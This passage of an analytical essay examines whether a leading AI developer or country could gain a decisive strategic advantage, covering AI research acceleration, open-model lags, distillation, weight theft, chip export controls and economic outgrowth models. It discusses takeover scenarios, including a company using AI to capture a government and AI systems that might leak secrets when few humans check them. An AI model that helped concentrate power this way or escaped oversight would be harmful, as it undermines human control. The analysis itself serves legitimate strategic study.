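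Kokotajlo later wrote, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), that he had made a different mistake, which none of the comments had caught. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 secret discoveries and the follower makes 100 a year, the follower is a year behind. If the follower's pace rises to 1,000 a year, the same 100 secrets keep it only about five weeks behind.

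He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars accelerating on the way to a motorway. If one sets off three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The formula at the start of this section describes the same situation. If 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that blows equally on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks greatly. The wind stands for public discoveries, which every project can use.

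When the field speeds up tenfold, the effect on a six-month lead depends on where the extra speed comes from. If each company's extra speed comes from its own AI, the follower stays six months behind, and the gap grows to five years of ordinary progress. If it comes from discoveries and tools that both can use, the gap stays at half a year of ordinary progress, and the follower is less than three weeks behind. Real cases will fall between these two, depending on how much the companies publish, copy and steal.

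Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years.

Christiano had objected for another reason. A company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them. If AI is making the economy grow very fast, that income would buy a lot of computing power, so the company would fall behind competitors that sold theirs. He thinks AI progress depends mainly on computing, energy and data, and much less on the insights of a few talented people. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would therefore already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

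One reply is that a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI laboratories earn money from their models this way while keeping many of their methods secret. A state has even less need to sell anything, because it can pay for a secret project out of taxes. Christiano accepts that a state could gain such a lead. Kokotajlo's review quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo answers that a company might not have to fight a government if it could use advanced AI to gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigns.

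### How many steps ahead?

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, a DSA requires AI at level 30 when competitors are at level 15. The formula shows how fast progress would have to be to produce that gap. Suppose each level takes six months at the ordinary pace, so that a follower six months behind is one level behind. If both companies move at twice the ordinary pace, the follower is two levels behind, and at ten times the pace it is ten levels behind. A six-month lead would reach the 15 levels needed for a DSA only at 15 times the ordinary pace.

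These numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate the difference between reaching AGI first and being far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without a DSA the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if those nations acted together, and that the others might catch up in time.

However, some steps may matter much more than others, as the sudden success of new models on AISI's Zero Energy network suggests. If a similar threshold existed in a field that could decide a conflict, such as finding submarines, a lead of one level might be enough while it lasted. Anyone who expects a lead of months to be decisive has to expect either such a threshold or very fast progress.

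### Is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence on the present pace comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

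The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not apply to more complicated work.

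Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) This is some evidence against the objections about chips and diminishing returns, but it comes from progress at only about twice the old pace. A chip shortage that hardly matters at that pace could still prevent a tenfold acceleration.

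Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Whether the acceleration will compound depends on r. A single doubling of the pace is too little evidence to estimate r, and part of that doubling had other causes.

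Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and calls it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

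OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures on how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

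People still have to do the work that the agents fail at, which limits how much the whole process can speed up. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Its staff still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

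### Is the gap between companies growing?

None of these measurements answers this question. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by the same factor, Anthropic may lead them by no more months than before, though each month now brings as much progress as two did before. If they have sped up more, its lead is shrinking.

METR also repeated its analysis with models from all developers, and the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may be progressing faster than its rivals, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

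Anthropic may think that its rivals could catch up. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least part of Anthropic's advantage therefore seems to be knowledge that others could use.

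OpenAI's figures also cover only one company, and *TasteVal* compares AI models with human experts. Other companies can pay to use Claude Opus 5.5, so its skill at choosing experiments could speed up research in many places at once, like the wind in Kokotajlo's example.

To measure how many months followers trail the leader, somebody would have to give the companies' best internal models the same tests at regular intervals and record how long each follower took to reach the leader's earlier scores. Tests of public models are a poor substitute because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. A follower that stays the same number of months behind could still fall further behind in capability, because the gap in capability doubles if the pace of progress doubles.

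## Can a leader stop its advances from reaching rivals?

If followers can copy most of what a leader discovers, the lead stays short however fast the leader moves. AI companies learn from one another through publications, hiring, paid access to models, free downloads and theft. So far, the best freely downloadable models have stayed a few months behind the best commercial ones.

### How far behind the followers are

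Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model is behind by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

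Others use different tests. The research institute Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

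Two estimates compare American and Chinese models directly. One is from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, who does not explain how he reached it. The other comes from internal discussions among researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek in October 2026. Michael Parekh (2026) reports it in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, citing The Information's article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

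| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Best American and Chinese models | 2 to 3 months |
| Raschka | Closed and open-weight models, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Closed and open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | Best American and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |
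| Barry | Closed and open-weight models, hacking skills only | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open-weight models, public and private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 months (private) |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train it on the questions by accident, which would explain why followers do worse on private ones. The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. A single release can also shorten the lag. DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, while Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, at 130 days behind.

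Open-weight models are also an imperfect proxy for Chinese AI. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, but Ergo is American, and ByteDance's popular chatbot Doubao is closed.

Some estimates measure the gap in scores instead of time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But a percentage gap on a benchmark doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Kimi's score of 337 is about 8 per cent below the 368 of Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Mozilla's data allow a more useful conversion, from months of lag to task length. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If that doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

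All the estimates based on benchmarks compare public models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The correction is simple in principle:

true lead = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

If the leader uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and the follower releases a comparable model three months later after one month of internal use, the leader's true lead is seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long these internal delays are. A leader whose AI was speeding up its research would have good reason to hold back its best models for longer, so its true lead could grow while the public gap stayed the same.

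### Published ideas

A follower can learn from a paper how a method works and that it succeeds, so it doesn't have to pay for the failed attempts. The follower still needs chips, training data and the many details that papers leave out.

Demonstrating a new capability can help rivals even if the developer doesn't publish a paper about it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published an account of how it had trained the model.

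A leader can stop publishing, and the leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are one example. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers who want credit for their work, and it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. But the leader can still read what everyone else publishes. Graylin notes that Chinese laboratories usually release detailed papers with their major models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. A secretive leader could therefore learn more from others' papers than it revealed, at least until its competitors became secretive too.

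### Staff who change jobs

People who leave a company take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Departing employees cannot take the company's chips, and cannot legally take its code or data, though some may try. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

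The leader can pay people more to stay, or divide its research so that each person knows only part of it. Dividing the work slows research because people who cannot discuss their work repeat one another's mistakes. Excluding foreigners would do even more harm. According to Graylin, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. An American company that refused to hire them would lose much of the available talent, and some of them would work for its competitors instead.

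### Distillation through paid access

To distil a leader's model, a follower sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The leader's intermediate reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how the model reached an answer. The follower does not get the model's weights or the methods used to build it. It also needs a good model to start from and chips for the training.

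In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models. In a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026), the agencies write that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They conclude that distillation makes it much faster and cheaper to develop a leading model, and that it is the core of these companies' strategy.

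Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) supports part of this account. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

China's commerce ministry made the same accusation against American companies in July 2026, saying that many of them had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) finds borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Graylin writes that one of these developers, the coding company Cursor, presented a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own model. But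 building on a model that its owner offers for download is different from distilling a closed model against its owner's terms of use.

Graylin also thinks that China's large share of papers and researchers makes it hard to attribute most of its progress to copying. Those figures show that China could do original research at this level, but they don't measure how much its companies rely on distillation. The DeepSeek researchers estimated that more directly. They expected the gap, which they put at three to six months, to grow to nine months if distillation became impossible, so by their estimate distillation saves three to six months. This is a guess that was reported second-hand, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their company's dependence on distillation in a private discussion.

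Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively. According to Chinese researchers cited by Parekh, the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These measures will sometimes catch honest customers. They also cannot stop a follower from buying conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026) considers this route particularly hard to close in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The only complete solution is to stop selling access, but the company would then lose the income that pays for its chips, which was Christiano's objection to a secretive leader.

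Distillation is limited because a follower cannot learn from a model that nobody outside the leader's company can use. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. If the American companies paused, distillation would help a follower close the remaining gap, but it would need to rely on its homegrown abilities to go much further.

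### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives followers the most for the least effort. They can run, modify and study the model without the owner's permission, but they don't get the means to build the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Followers may also lack users to provide feedback, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on such feedback as a technical area that closed laboratories could dominate.

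The leading American companies avoid this leak by keeping their best models closed, but they give up some influence over developers who build on open models instead. Graylin counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

A leader cannot prevent other companies from releasing their model weights. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one, according to Mozilla, and an American ban would not have bound Moonshot, a Chinese company. No one can recall a model once people have copied it. As long as some strong follower keeps releasing its weights, every other follower can start from that level, including countries and companies that could never have trained such a model themselves. So a leader may be unable to get more than a few months ahead of anyone in public models, even if only one competitor can keep up by itself.

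### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies the leader's weights gets the results of years of research in one file, possibly for a model the leader has not released. The thief can use the model without understanding how it was made, but needs chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the thief could run about a tenth as many copies. If the speed of AI research is proportional to the number of copies doing it, each doubling of software efficiency would then take the thief ten times as long. The theft would briefly erase the leader's software advantage, but the gap would reopen unless the thief also stole the next model.

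In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably keep out:

1. **SL1:** amateurs.
2. **SL2:** professional hackers who attack whatever looks easy.
3. **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. **SL4:** ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. **SL5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which might involve a thousand specialists and cost up to $1 billion.

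For the higher levels, Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, letting very few people access them, and protecting the weights even while the model runs. They thought SL5 was not yet possible and would take years of work with government help.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard that required two people to authorise sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Model weights are so large that copying them out at the limited speed gives defenders time to notice. The standard was designed mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, so it came closest to RAND's SL3. Companies may have improved their security since then, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much, because publishing the details of a defence helps attackers.

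Graylin cites 2026 reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the accidental leak that year of the source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither incident involved the theft of weights, but both suggest that ordinary mistakes still happen at a leading company. AI has also made attacks cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's hardest network at low cost, which suggests that any network may be at risk if its defenders do not have equally good AI.

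Security at SL4 or SL5 would slow the leader down. Researchers work faster when they can load a model and change it freely, and customers want the model to run in data centres around the world. A company that locked its weights in a few isolated buildings would be much safer from theft but would do less research and sell less.

### Chips and export controls

Every follower needs chips, however it learns about the leader's work. Chips are also easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects that few companies can make.

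In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the type, size and number of rooftop cooling units, then inferred the number of chips from that capacity and the type of chips from what Huawei was selling at the time. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

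Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, is a major bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

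Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews, cites an estimate that these companies would have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Moonshot did most of its work with Nvidia chips on hardware rented abroad, and Parekh reports that rented chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

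In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route with a rule it described as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China now need a licence for advanced chips, as do most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its overseas data centre plans (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

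Export controls can limit how many experiments a follower runs, how large a model it trains and how many copies it uses. They cannot stop it from reading papers, hiring people or downloading weights, and Reuters notes that distillation could undercut them by letting Chinese developers draw on American models. In *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), experts told AFP that the controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. That will take years, and a delay of a few years may be enough for the United States if AGI is close, but would be of little use if AGI is 20 years away.

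Graylin argues that controls cannot preserve the gap between models, because the gap shrank from over a year to two or three months while the controls were getting stricter. But it might have shrunk even faster without them, and Chinese companies could still smuggle and rent chips for most of that period. Smuggling, renting and distillation are all harder now, so the next year should be a better test of the controls.

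A country with few chips can be only months behind because it needs only enough of them to train one good model. Its total supply determines how many people can use the model and how much research the country can do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this distinction when it predicted that China would match American models within the year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. The prediction about models was too optimistic for China, but the distinction will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because the researchers will then be copies of a model and the side with more chips will be able to run more of them.

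### Would the leaks dry up?

Kokotajlo thinks that leaks would matter much less in an intelligence explosion, for two reasons. The first is that people spy, change jobs and take products apart at a human pace. If the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the ordinary rate, and a secret takes three months to reach the follower, the leader will have made another 25 years of ordinary progress by then. The second reason is that hardly any humans would know the secrets. A foreign agency cannot place a human spy in a research team made up of AI systems. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have little trouble keeping those systems from leaking, and to become much harder to hack.

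The argument from speed depends on the follower's AI being far behind. If the follower can use AI to copy at ten times the human pace, copying takes nine days instead of three months, and the leader makes about two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. The follower also starts with clues that the inventor did not have. Kokotajlo accepts that if both sides had equally good AI, copying would speed up almost as much as invention. His argument therefore works best for a leader that already has a large lead in capability, and it does less to explain how a leader gets one. Until AI does most of the research, people will know the secrets and can take them to a competitor.

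His second reason is most convincing for hiring. The leader could also stop publishing. But distillation does not depend on what any human knows. A follower's software can collect millions of the model's answers in days, and it could keep doing so for as long as the leader sold access. Other companies would also continue to release open-weight models, though a model six months behind would be worth less when six months meant decades of ordinary progress.

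A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished product, so it hardly matters how few people understand the research behind it. Better AI might make the leader's computers almost impossible to break into, but it would have to do so early, because one theft at the start of an intelligence explosion could give the rival its own automated researcher.

Keeping the secrets from humans also means that fewer people understand the AI systems well enough to check what they are doing. Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside each company would increase the number of people who know the secrets, and so would government oversight. If nobody checks, the leader has to trust its AI systems not to pass the secrets on.

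## Could a leader outgrow every rival without fighting?

A country might make its rivals irrelevant just by growing much faster. Something similar happened when the Industrial Revolution let some countries pull away from the rest, after centuries in which most economies grew at similarly slow rates. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with that period and sets out the Trump administration's aim of "American AI dominance".

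Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the intelligence explosion estimates described earlier, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm if it came to produce nearly all of the world's output. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

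### Why the larger economy would pull away

If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson expects AGI and robots to end this pattern because a country could then use its output to make more workers. The extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so the growth rate itself would rise. He illustrates this with the equation

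Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose that two countries start with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output, do not trade or copy each other, and have a k of 0.05.

| Year | Larger country's output (growth rate) | Smaller country's output (growth rate) | Larger country's share |
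|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 (3%) | 0.4 (2%) | 60% |
| 20 | 1.5 (7.5%) | 0.67 (3.3%) | 69% |
| 30 | 6 (30%) | 1 (5%) | 86% |
| 33 | 60 (300%) | 1.2 (6%) | 98% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output at 33 years and 4 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. Until it does, the smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, 16 years and 8 months behind. Because growth speeds up, this constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in output, as it does with AI capability.

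The lead in this example comes from the size of the economies. Both countries get the new technology in the same year, and the larger one wins because, at today's slow growth rates, even a moderately smaller economy would need many years to reach the larger one's current size. A head start in AI is usually much shorter than that, so growth would have to be much faster for the head start to have the same effect.

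Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow without any new technology. Binder uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how quickly factories, power stations and robots could reproduce themselves without human workers. The estimate is that output could double about once a year. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no one to staff them, but an automated economy could reinvest most of its output.

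If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder notes, but a six-month head start means only 1.4 times. For a six-month head start to give a hundredfold advantage, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks such fast doubling may eventually be possible, but growth would be much slower at first. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again.

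*The AI industrial explosion*, a technical post on the same method, says most economists expect far less, usually a few percentage points of extra growth at best. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" will hold growth back, because the tasks people still do slowly limit total output even when machines do most tasks. Their results are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation. Binder answers the weak-links objection by arguing that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good answer for factory work that most people could learn, but a weaker one for tasks that take rare skills or a fixed amount of time.

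### Trade, copying and precedent

Davidson considers four objections to the equation, the first of which is that it leaves out trade between countries. If countries trade extensively, the bloc they form grows like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if everyone got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

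Davidson thinks that leading in AI could lift the United States above this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the world total. The same rise in China's output would give China two thirds. But much of Britain's rise came before the Industrial Revolution, and Britain still produced only 8 per cent of world output at the end of it. An alliance might reach the threshold more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent, though they would fall below half if Canada alone left.

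But no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that if a country with more than half of world output stopped trading, everyone's output might fall to a third of its previous level, which would leave that country's share unchanged. The loss would not last long if output were doubling every year. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But its share would stay the same only if everyone lost about equally, and it could lose more than the others if they controlled something it could not quickly replace.

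Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had invented. AI secrets can leak in many ways, and there is also an economic reason to expect the technology to spread. An American company that sells a new machine abroad keeps the profit, but foreigners learn from the machine, so the United States loses some of its future share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to block many sales that make the country richer.

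Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are also outside the United States. American companies could earn more from AGI by combining it with these resources than by keeping it at home. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains, and the German government could tax whatever they produced. Kokotajlo gives less weight to where the factories are. He points out that European colonisers built many factories, mines and railways in Africa and India, and that this did not stop Europe from dominating those places.

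The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. If 100 people control equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away. The members might also find a way to make binding promises, or take the risk. The objection is more serious for an alliance than for a single country, because an alliance has no government above it.

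He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort. It might if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He thinks a more likely case is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

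A leader might gain a military advantage long before it produced 99 per cent of world output. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which Kokotajlo once thought was enough for a great power to conquer the world. They also consider whether authoritarian countries could build up industry faster, and so win the industrial race despite losing the race to AGI.

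### Keeping the lead by claiming space

Even a very large economic lead might be temporary. Once the leader had made nearly every possible discovery, its growth would slow and its rivals would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that controlled the rest would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

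How much this adds depends on how countries would divide the solar system. If each took a share in proportion to its output, a country with 90 per cent of world output could make that share permanent but not increase it. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60 per cent might end up with more than 99 per cent. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely, but he notes that other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw this coming. The leader could reach unclaimed resources peacefully, but keeping others away would probably require at least a threat of force.

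### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson argues that it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first automate AI research and gain a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It might prolong the monopoly by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging competitors. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labour but still need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital.

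The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far more than any company could buy, so a company trying to outgrow its rivals would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson estimates that just after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion when the competitor caught up.

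Davidson later decided that he had started measuring the company's lead too early. Competitors would not catch up until the software intelligence explosion had ended, and by then the company would have much better AI for designing robots. He found the scenario more plausible after this change, though he still thought it unlikely. One advantage a company has over a country is that a single management can refuse deals that would spread its technology. Its main disadvantage is that it would be building enormous industrial power under a government with strong reasons to intervene.

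### Would the two explosions overlap?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson underestimates how much a leader could gain from a small lead. They disagree mainly about timing. If the software intelligence explosion ends years before automated industry stops growing, followers will get equally good AI while most of the world's factories are still outside the leader's control, and can then catch up or nearly catch up.

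Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to start designing robots and converting factories while it is still improving itself. He thinks that by the time a follower had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader could have more than half of the productive capacity that mattered for further growth. It could then stop trading and outgrow everyone else. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could do this if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But he concedes that the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

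Davidson accepts that a leader could outgrow the world if it had more than half of the relevant capital within six months, but he doubts physical capital would double fast enough so soon. He also thinks existing companies would have a strong bargaining position. For example, ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chip-making machine, or wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, steal its data or place orders with its suppliers. Davidson expects ordering from the suppliers to take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of their output.

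Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double for the first time. This supports Davidson, but the estimate is based on 2017 technology. Kokotajlo's case depends on superintelligence inventing much faster ways to build things, perhaps including microscopic robots. He puts the chance that it could do this in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

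In Davidson's equation, a country's growth depends only on the size of its economy. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, separates several kinds of feedback and asks when they are strong enough to make an early lead grow. He follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- **Technology (T):** how good each side's AI and production methods are.
- **Deployment (D):** how widely each economy uses AI.
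- **Hardware (H):** how much AI each side has the chips, data centres and energy to run.

He measures the gaps as logarithms, so zero means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Writing T′, D′ and H′ for the yearly change in each gap, and Y for the gap in income per person, his equations are:

T′ = s₁ + a₁T + β × min(D, H)

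D′ = s₂ + a₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

H′ = s₃ + a₃H + μY

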